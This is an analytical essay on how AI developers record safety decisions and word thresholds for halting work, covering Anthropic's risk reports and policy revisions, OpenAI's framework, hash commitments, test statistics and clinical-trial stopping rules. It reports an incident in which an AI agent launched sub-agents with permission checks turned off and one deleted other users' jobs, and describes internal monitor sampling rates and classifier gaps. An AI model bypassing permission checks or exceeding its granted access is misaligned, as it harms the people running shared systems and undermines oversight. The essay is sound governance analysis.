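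Two of these rules were stricter in February. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on the draft, and all staff with ordinary clearance saw the full report. Anthropic attributed the narrower circulation to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The reviewers also no longer have to be separate, so the policy would now allow the drafters' own teammates to supply the feedback. In the changelog, Anthropic described this change only as a revision to "how we use internal feedback".

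A risk report is also not quite a decision record, because it covers models already in use and can appear months after the decisions it explains. When Anthropic starts using a model internally between reports, it must explain in the next one how it decided and whether the decision still looks reasonable. It must publish within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed the reports because no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. They also pointed out that Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

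In its second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Accounts by The Next Web and by *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings, show how much of that decision became public:

| Part of the record | The August 2026 misalignment rating |
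|---|---|
| Question | How likely were Anthropic's models, as of 15 July, to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment? |
| Evidence | Incidents in cybersecurity tests, including British government tests whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet reviewed |
| Rule applied | Unclear: Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, and raised it because of uncertainty |
| Who decided | Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
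| Objections | Senior staff argued both for and against the change |
| What would reopen it | The next report, or an earlier analysis if a significantly riskier model arrives |

Anthropic openly acknowledged that its argument and its rating were only weakly connected. But if the argument supports one rating and the company publishes another, a reader can't work out how much worse the evidence would have to get before the rating rose again. Even the disagreement among senior staff came to light indirectly. Anthropic had one of its own Claude models write a review of the draft, and that review revealed the disagreement.

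### OpenAI's reviews and system cards

OpenAI separates safety advice from the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, staff summarise a model's test results in a capabilities report and its protections in a safeguards report. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reads both reports and advises whether to treat the model as having crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, or decide without the group. A committee of the board oversees the process.

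OpenAI promised to keep an internal record of the reports and of the group's decision and reasoning, and to let employees ask for a summary. For major releases, it also promised to publish an account of the tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, which it usually does in a system card. It may summarise or redact this account to protect safety or intellectual property. It did not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so if leadership overrules the group, the public may never find out.

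The system card for ChatGPT agent, from July 2025, is a typical example. OpenAI wrote that, as a precaution, it was treating the model as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Readers learn the decision and the main reason for it, but not whether anyone on the advisory group disagreed.

A system card is closer in time to the decision than a risk report, because it normally comes out with the model. This also means the public mostly sees records of decisions to release. If the advisory group persuaded OpenAI to shelve a model, there might be no card.

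### Four lapses that Anthropic reported itself

Internal records have exposed lapses that outsiders could hardly have found. In October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy, it reviewed its first year and listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the rules:

| What the first policy required | What Anthropic did | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
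| Tests at three-month intervals | Finished the most recent round three days late | The interval became six months |
| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used other tasks without updating the policy, as one reading required | Anthropic clarified the wording |
| Serious efforts to draw out a model's full ability | Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as having the model reason step by step | Anthropic began tracking such gaps |
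| Tests that would give warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold scale-up away | Did not explicitly design the tests in one domain to do this | Informal estimates replaced the fixed margin |

The third lapse is the best evidence for keeping records. The staff who ran the tests had already disclosed the missing techniques in Anthropic's internal Capability Report. The three-day delay came to light because someone had recorded the dates.

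Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could not check this judgment, because the report that disclosed the third lapse was internal and Anthropic did not name the domain in the fourth. The account is convincing evidence that the four lapses happened, since a company has little reason to invent failures, but it can't establish that there were no others.

Anthropic also announced the lapses together with a new policy that relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet. It argued that its testers had to rush to meet the three-month interval and that nobody could yet measure a sixfold margin with confidence. Both arguments are plausible, but a developer that rewrites each rule it fails to meet will always look compliant. Anthropic at least set out the old rule, the lapse and the new rule in one place, which let readers judge the changes.

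### How a hash fixes a record without revealing it

A developer may have good reasons to keep a record private for years. Staff may also write more candidly if they don't expect to see their words in the press next week. But a developer can quietly edit a private record. A cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that Zhu used for framework files, removes that possibility:

1. The developer finishes the record and saves the exact file, m.
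2. It generates a long random string, r, and joins it to the file.
3. It runs the result through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a number of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. In symbols, h = H(r ‖ m), where ‖ means "joined to".
4. It publishes h, and nothing else, somewhere that carries a reliable date and that it can't edit later, such as a newspaper.
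5. When the time comes, it hands over the file and the random string. Anyone can repeat the third step and compare the result with the published hash.

Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. To swap in another text, the developer would need two files with the same hash, and finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. The random string keeps the contents secret. Without it, an outsider who suspected that the record was just the word "approved" or "refused" could hash both words and see which matched.

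A published hash proves the latest date a file could have been written, but not the earliest. If the hash appeared in a newspaper on 1 March, the file existed by then but may be much older. For safety decisions, the latest date is the more useful one, because if the hash was public before the model's release, the developer can't have written the record afterwards to explain away an accident. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out methods of this kind in 1991, and Surety, a company built on their work, later printed hashes among the notices in the *New York Times*.

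Publishing a record's hash doesn't show that the record is true. A memo claiming that testers found no problems can be hashed even if nobody ran the tests. A developer could also write one memo approving a release and another refusing it, publish both hashes, and later reveal only the memo that suits it. This would be harder if the developer had to publish one numbered hash for each release decision, with every record containing the hash of the one before, because outsiders could then ask to see the record for any number. But a decision that nobody wrote down would leave no gap in the numbering. The developer might also lose a record or refuse to reveal it, which is a reason to leave a copy with an outside body.

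Redacted documents need one more step, since removing a paragraph changes the hash. The developer can hash each section with its own random string, then publish a single hash of the list of hashes. It can later release one section and prove that it belonged to the original. If Anthropic did this with its risk reports, it could publish a redacted passage years later and readers could confirm that it matched the original.

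### Records written to support a decision already made

The executives who approve Anthropic's risk reports also decide what to build and release, and most of the models in a report are already in use when it appears. If they approved a report that found the risks unacceptable, they would be admitting that their own decision was wrong. Karnofsky described a similar pressure under the company's old policy. The August report is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't always give in to this pressure, because the company published a less favorable rating than its own argument supported.

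Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) shows how a written record can leave out objections to a decision. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. After NASA officials challenged the engineers' data, Thiokol's managers conferred in private and reversed the advice. NASA then asked for the new recommendation in writing. Thiokol faxed back a page in which it acknowledged that the cold would make the seals stiffer and slower to close, but recommended launching. It did not mention that its engineers had argued against the launch, and the top NASA officials responsible for the final decision never heard about the argument.

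Vaughan's main conclusion is more troubling for anyone who relies on paperwork, because she found that managers had largely followed the safety rules. A common explanation of the disaster was that they had knowingly broken the rules under pressure to launch. The design did not allow for any damage to the seals, but seals had been damaged on earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and took the problem through NASA's formal reviews as an acceptable risk. Each accepted case made the next one look normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

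An AI developer that accepted slightly weaker evidence at each release could produce equally tidy records, none of which would look wrong on its own. To notice the decline in standards, a reader would have to compare the records of several releases with each other and with the original rule.

Yet Vaughan could reconstruct all this only because NASA and Thiokol had written so much down. Their records included a July 1985 memo in which the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that a failure of the seals could cost lives. Because the memo was dated, nobody could dismiss the warning as hindsight.

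### Missing and withheld records

Sometimes the relevant record was never made. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, during which roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it searched them with a Claude model, which marked 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the filters. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap had probably done no harm, but also that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

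In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company found out from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

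Other records stay private. The August report lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's model weights. The company redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so readers know that most of the controls have weaknesses but not which ones. It also withheld the simple ways to switch off its internal monitoring because it feared that future models would learn them from their training data. That reason is sensible, but these are the facts outsiders would most want to check. A few reviewers see more. METR, for example, read a private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

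The Claude model that reviewed the draft had access to internal messages, documents and code. It wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about whether its models were aligned, when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. The review is a weak check because it took only 24 minutes and the reviewer was the company's own product, a conflict of interest that the review disclosed. Still, Anthropic published the criticism of its redactions when it could have left it out.

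Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), at first doubted that Anthropic's risk reports were worth having. He changed his mind because the August report contained so much that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. His favourable view assumes that Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst, which readers of the public version can't verify.

### When the paperwork drifts away from the work

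Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the classic account of this problem in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they often check whether it has a system for controlling itself. Organisations respond by producing the documents that auditors know how to check. Power described two ways this can go wrong. Staff may keep the paperwork separate from their work and carry on as before, or they may shift their work towards whatever is easiest to document. In the first case, an audit reassures outsiders even though they learn little from it about the work.

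Power interprets how auditing spread through finance and public services, mostly in Britain. He did not measure how often audits turn into rituals, so his work does not show that they usually do. But some AI safety procedures fit his description. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, and says the review will not look at "substantive outcomes". The company could therefore pass by completing every form, even if the judgements recorded on them were poor.

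The best reply to Power is to include details in the record that someone can check against the work itself. A statement like "We monitor internal use of our models" is almost impossible to disprove. In the August report, Anthropic instead gave sampling rates for its monitors. One monitor checks 25% of the consequential actions that models take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. A reviewer with access to the logs could test those figures by counting the checks for a given week.

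## What makes a threshold for halting work checkable?

A halting threshold is meant to make a safety decision easier to judge by stating beforehand which result would make the developer stop. Loose wording can defeat this purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This amounts to a promise to halt, but outsiders could hardly show that Anthropic had broken it, because it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

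### The parts of a halting threshold

An outsider can check a promise to halt work only if it specifies which dangerous AI ability it covers, which test measures that ability, what score triggers the halt, and who judges the result. The promise also has to specify what work must stop, how soon, and what would allow the developer to start again.

This invented promise covers all seven parts. A developer worries about models that can break into well-defended company networks on their own. Before training ends, an outside laboratory seals a set of 40 hacking tasks, which it later runs and scores itself. If the model completes 20 or more, the developer will stop training it and switch it off inside the company within 24 hours. Work can resume once the laboratory has spent 200 hours trying to get past the model's safeguards and failed.

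Each part of the commitment closes a loophole. Without a deadline, the developer could keep training while it prepared to stop. Without a condition for restarting, it could pause for a few hours and claim to have kept its commitment. If the commitment covered only public release, staff could keep using the model inside the company.

### How three developers word their thresholds

The table below compares one threshold from each of three developers. Anthropic's, from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is for AI that automates AI research, the only ability for which the company still promises a delay. OpenAI's is the "Critical" level for hacking, and Google DeepMind's is for AI that speeds up AI research. Italics mark the parts that the company decides by judgement rather than measurement.

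| Part | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI that replaces Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | AI that speeds up AI progress |
| Test | *None fixed in advance* | *Chosen by the company* | *Early-warning tests chosen by the company* |
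| Score | All research staff replaced at no more than five times the cost, or *double the expected rate of progress* | *None stated in the framework* | *"Substantially" faster than historical rates* |
| Judge | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of senior staff | Internal councils |
| What stops | Development and release *"as needed"*, in two competitive situations only | Further development | *Possibly* development or release |
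| How soon | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
| Restart | *A "strong argument" that the risk is contained*, or the loss of Anthropic's lead | *Safeguards that meet a standard OpenAI sets* | *"Adequate" safeguards* |

OpenAI's wording may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, and Zhu counted ten commitments that became stronger and six that became weaker, so some of the company's 2025 wording may now be firmer.

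Only Anthropic's threshold contains numbers, and even those are hard to apply. Anthropic would more or less have to try replacing its entire research staff with models to learn whether they could do the work at five times the cost.

OpenAI has the firmest rule on what must stop. At the Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. But OpenAI decides what counts as good enough, so it also controls when the halt ends. Google DeepMind promises less. Its 2024 framework let it add other protocols instead of a hold, and in 2025 it wrote only that its response "may" involve a hold.

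In all three companies, the people who judge the result work for the company that would bear the cost of stopping.

### Why would a company bind itself in advance?

The philosopher Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to explain why people limit their own future choices. Ulysses knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast. An AI developer can foresee a similar temptation, because by the time a dangerous model exists, the company has paid to train it, customers are waiting and a rival may be weeks behind. The developer can think about the risk more calmly a year earlier.

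An early promise also helps a company plan, because it can hire people to build the safeguards it knows a future model will need. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams, including security and red-teaming, had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. If companies can release powerful models only with strong safeguards, they also have a reason to compete at building them.

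Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself from the mast, a developer can release itself from its promise. If nobody enforces the promise, the developer will probably keep it only while stopping work would hurt the company less than being seen to break its word. Stopping hurts more as models improve, because the model that crosses a threshold is likely to be the company's most valuable one, so the promise becomes less reliable unless the damage from breaking it grows too. That damage may not grow, especially if the wording is loose enough for the company to deny that it broke anything.

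Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause shows how this can happen. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could no longer promise to keep risks acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. If one developer paused and others didn't, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely. Changing the policy openly beforehand was more honest than breaking it under pressure, but it also removed the promise before the situation that would have tested it most.

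### What a score on 40 tasks can miss

Even a precisely worded threshold can fail because test scores depend partly on luck. In the invented promise, the developer stops if the model completes 20 of the 40 tasks. Suppose the model succeeds at half of all such tasks, which is the level the developer fears. Its score will vary like the number of heads in 40 coin tosses, so it can fall below 20 by chance.

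If p is the model's true success rate and the tasks are independent, the chance of completing exactly k of them is:

P(k) = C(40, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 40. With p at 0.5, the probabilities of all scores from 0 to 19 add up to about 0.44. The developer would therefore miss this model about 44% of the time, even though it has the ability the threshold describes.

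If the developer lowers the warning line from 20 successful tasks to 14, it misses the same model only about 2% of the time. But it will also stop work on some models that are well short of dangerous, including about 30% of those whose true success rate is 30%.

| True success rate | Chance of stopping at 20 or more | Chance of stopping at 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Under 1% | 30% |
| 40% | 13% | 79% |
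| 50% | 56% | 98% |
| 60% | 93% | Over 99% |

A longer test reduces both kinds of mistake. With 160 tasks and a warning line at 67, the developer would miss the 50% model less than 2% of the time and stop the 30% model only about once in a thousand tests. This works only if the tasks are independent, because forty versions of the same puzzle provide little more information than one.

More tasks don't help if the testers use the model badly. Suppose they give it poor tools, so a model that could succeed half the time succeeds only 40% of the time. The short test, with its line at 14, would miss this model about 21% of the time, while the long test, with its line at 67, would miss it about two-thirds of the time. The long test does worse because its greater precision allowed the developer to set the line closer to the threshold, which left less margin for poor testing.

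A developer could also repeat the test until it got the result it wanted. If it ran the 40-task test three times on the 50% model, with fresh tasks each time, at least one score would fall below 20 about 82% of the time. A checkable threshold therefore has to specify the number of runs and which ones count.

### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

A stricter rule addresses this kind of uncertainty by requiring a developer to act when it "cannot rule out" that a model has a dangerous ability. In the invented example, a model at the feared level would score 13 or less only about 2% of the time, so a score that low is good evidence that the ability is absent. At 14 or above, the developer can't be confident of this, so it treats the model as dangerous and stops work, even though the model may lack the ability.

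Anthropic moved towards this rule in October 2024, when it began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below its thresholds. OpenAI used the same reasoning in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra and paused some work.

Halting work whenever a developer cannot rule out the ability protects people better than waiting for proof, but an outsider can't check whether the developer follows this rule unless it says how much doubt it will accept. A company willing to miss the 50% model 13% of the time could set its threshold for halting at a score of 17, and would then clear a model that scored 16. A company willing to miss it only 2% of the time would halt work on the same model, yet both could truthfully say they follow the rule.

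The rule also becomes less useful when the tests become too easy for the models. A low score on an easy test, such as a set of biology questions, is reassuring. But once models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer provide that reassurance, and every new model will cross the same threshold.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that developers could in principle run within about a year. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. A model that succeeded might still be unable to help with a real weapon, but no remaining practical test could show this. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model had the dangerous ability, and act accordingly. Such tests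 are slow and expensive, so a developer that waits until its easy tests have stopped working may not have time to build one.

### The case for flexible thresholds

Companies wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew how to measure them. Karnofsky pointed out that none of the companies explained in their early frameworks how they had chosen their thresholds, but he didn't blame them, because thorough research could have taken years and models might have become dangerous in the meantime.

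Some of those early choices turned out badly. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't call for stronger safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further tests. If Anthropic had been unable to change the rule, it would have had to spend time and money on protections it no longer thought necessary.

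Fixed tests can also go out of date. Anthropic wrote that its most accurate tests changed so often that its board could not practically approve them in advance. It also warned that tests chosen beforehand could miss new dangers or trigger action too early.

Revisions can make a threshold clearer too. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could "significantly help" teams make biological or chemical weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, the test has been whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon now only needs to be as damaging as COVID-19. The new threshold requires a more capable model but covers less destructive weapons, so it is weaker in one respect and stronger in the other. But experts can debate whether a model could replace a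 specialist more concretely than whether it could "significantly help".

These are good reasons to let tests change between models, but not to let a developer choose the test after it has seen the score. The developer could keep the same definition of the ability it fears, and the same risk it accepts of missing that ability, from model to model, then pick the best available tests before each new model is ready. If the tests have to stay secret, it could publish a hash of them, as it could for a decision record. A later change to the ability or the accepted risk would then stand out from an ordinary improvement in testing.

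### Vague words and missing numbers

The early frameworks depended on words that people can interpret very differently. Karnofsky quoted Google's "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance" and Anthropic's "substantially increase the risk". He thought such wording was workable while models failed even easy tests, because they fell below the threshold on almost any interpretation. The choice of interpretation matters much more once a model is close to the threshold.

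Revisions haven't always made thresholds more precise. Zhu examined 69 material changes to the thresholds and triggers in developers' frameworks and found that developers repeatedly removed numbers. For example, Google DeepMind's AI research threshold used to measure acceleration against the pace of 2020–2024 and gave "2x" as an example. The new wording mentions only "historical rates".

The "2x" was only an example, so the old wording did not strictly oblige Google DeepMind to act at that point. Removing the dates that fixed the baseline may matter more. Suppose AI progress ran at one unit a year from 2020 to 2024, rose to 1.5 in 2025 and 2026, and reached 2 in 2027. Under the old wording, progress in 2027 would be twice the baseline. It would be 1.75 times the average for 2020 to 2026, and 1.33 times the average for the previous two years. When progress speeds up gradually, a moving baseline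 rises too, which can make the acceleration look much smaller.

Anthropic kept a number in its AI research threshold but changed the baseline. In February 2026, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at 2018–2024 rates into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, changed it to progress at double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and nobody can observe that rate once AI is helping.

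In July, Anthropic added that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate it had observed before AI contributed significantly. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better methods together, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This change made the threshold easier to check against past data but harder to reach, because both comparisons now have to hold.

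Applying the threshold still requires judgement, because Anthropic counts progress that it "observes or expects". In November 2026 it used its expectations of future models to decide that it had met the threshold, according to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

A numerical threshold is useful only if the number tracks the danger. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has suggested that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a shared threshold. Outsiders could compare perplexity across companies if everyone used the same text. But perplexity measures general ability, so a model's score wouldn't show whether it could break into a bank. OpenAI also hasn't specified the level at which developers would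 have to act.

### If a competitor moves first

All three developers have written clauses that make some of their duties depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

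Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, the situation many people fear most. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. This doubt about competitors can release Anthropic from its duty to delay, whereas doubt about a model leads to more caution under the "cannot rule out" rule.

Anthropic has written that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in November 2026 it voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But outsiders can't tell from a promise to consider pausing when the next pause is due.

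OpenAI's clause is easier to check. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A release is public, so outsiders could at least argue about whether this condition had been met. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was less specific, writing in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

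There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, another company's pause may protect few people and could leave the careless company in front. But every company can make this argument at once. If three developers each promise to stop only if the other two do, each can truthfully say that the others are still working, and all three can continue without breaking their promises.

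A shared rule would avoid this, which is one reason OpenAI has proposed common thresholds and Amodei wants legal speed limits. Until one exists, a developer that relaxes a duty could name the rival and the model, describe the missing safeguards, and publish its evidence before acting. Outsiders could then check whether the excuse was true, though the clause would be no stricter.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

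Medical researchers have long experience with deciding in advance when to stop a trial. In many large clinical trials, they write down how often someone will examine the results and what difference between the groups would justify ending the trial early. An independent committee looks at the data as they come in. The company that makes the drug and the doctors who treat the patients normally don't see the comparison between the groups, so their hopes can't influence its interpretation.

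How often researchers check a trial's data matters for the same reason as how often a developer runs a test. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and his colleagues showed that a researcher who checks the data five times, using the usual 5% standard each time, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. Researchers therefore often require much stronger evidence to stop a trial early than they do at its planned end.

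The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the United States showed why independence is valuable. It tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Many doctors already prescribed these drugs and expected them to save lives. In April 1989 the monitoring committee recommended stopping two of them because too many patients were dying. Debra Echt and her colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that, in the final count, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

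A stopping rule in a clinical trial still leaves room for judgement. Monitoring committees usually treat the statistical limits as guidance, and also weigh side effects and evidence from other trials. They advise the trial's sponsor, which makes the final decision. Unlike in AI, the people who interpret the results have no stake in continuing, and they agreed on the rule before they saw any data.

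AI developers could copy these two features, but much of the rest doesn't apply to AI. A trial committee counts deaths and compares them with those in a control group. A developer is trying to prevent a catastrophe that may never have happened before, so it has to rely on substitutes such as hacking tasks, and it has no control group. The drug also stays the same throughout the trial, whereas a developer may retrain its model or give it new tools a week after the test.

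Stopping also has different consequences in AI development than in a drug trial. When a trial ends early, its patients stop taking the drug, and the company generally can't sell a new drug without a regulator's approval. If one AI developer stops, its rivals can carry on. An independent committee could tell the public that a model had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't make the other companies stop.

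## Did developers stop when they reached their thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reached points where their own frameworks called for stronger safeguards or a halt. In May 2025 Anthropic gave a new model stronger safeguards, days after narrowing the threats those safeguards had to cover. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its work on a model, which it released in September. The rules that applied in each case are public, but outsiders know much less about what the companies did, and most of what they know comes from the companies themselves.

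### Claude Opus 4 and the narrower security standard

In spring 2025, Anthropic's policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its deployment protections are meant to keep users from getting that help. Because a thief could run the model without any filters, ASL-3 also includes security protections against copying the model's weights. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic had to find other measures that gave the same assurance or hold the model back.

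Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never applied to a model before. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic said in its announcement that it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had been able to do for every earlier model. In one test, small groups of people spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Writing a plan is only part of acquiring a weapon, but given this result Anthropic could not be confident that the model gave novices little help.

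The company relied mainly on classifiers for the deployment half. These are separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. For the security half, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weight files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives staff a chance to notice.

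Anthropic had changed the security half eight days before the release. Until then, its policy had listed internal employees among the possible thieves. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as anyone who had, or could temporarily obtain, access to systems that process model weights. The standard still covered employees without such access.

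Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI models, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute. He pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees had this access, and that it could be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could keep out criminal gangs without meeting the original standard, because hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic considered the change minor and argued that stolen weights were not a large part of the danger from amateurs.

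Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since an amateur who wants help is more likely to use the chatbot than to steal the model. But this was just as true when Anthropic wrote the stricter standard, before a release depended on it. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company could not have met the old wording by 22 May. Staff might have noticed only while preparing for the release that the wording covered more than they had intended. An internal assessment against the old wording, dated before 14 May, would settle the question.

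Under the amended rule, Anthropic did not have to stop, because it judged that its safeguards were ready. Outsiders can confirm the two texts and their dates. They can also try to get past the classifiers, and hundreds of people have tried for rewards from Anthropic. But they can't check who is able to copy the model's weights. The classifiers also had a gap that no customer could have found, because it was on the platforms where contractors rate and test models.

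### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Some of its staff defended this as a firm promise. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy.

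The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it changed between versions. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. From the second version, it could also loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

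Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, reversed the starting point:

| Question | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What if Anthropic can't put the required safeguards in place? | It pauses development and release | It makes no general promise to pause |
| How do rivals affect its safeguards? | It starts with strict ones and may relax them if rivals are careless | It starts with looser ones and adds stricter ones if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead |
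| Will it protect its weights from state-backed thieves? | Yes, at higher capability levels | It recommends this for the whole industry |
| Will it keep its ASL-3 protections? | Yes | Yes, whatever rivals do |

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals such as developing a method of attacking its own systems that outperforms all its paid outside testers combined. Anthropic promised to grade its progress openly but described the goals as "nonbinding". It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same.

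Later versions have not restored the general promise. Version 3.4 keeps only the conditional promise to delay for models that could automate AI research.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was competition from less careful developers, and the second was the lack of regulation. It had hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, governments would see the danger and help with protections that no company could manage alone. Instead, it wrote, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The third reason was the difficulty of those protections. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

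The third reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had become available by the time such studies finished.

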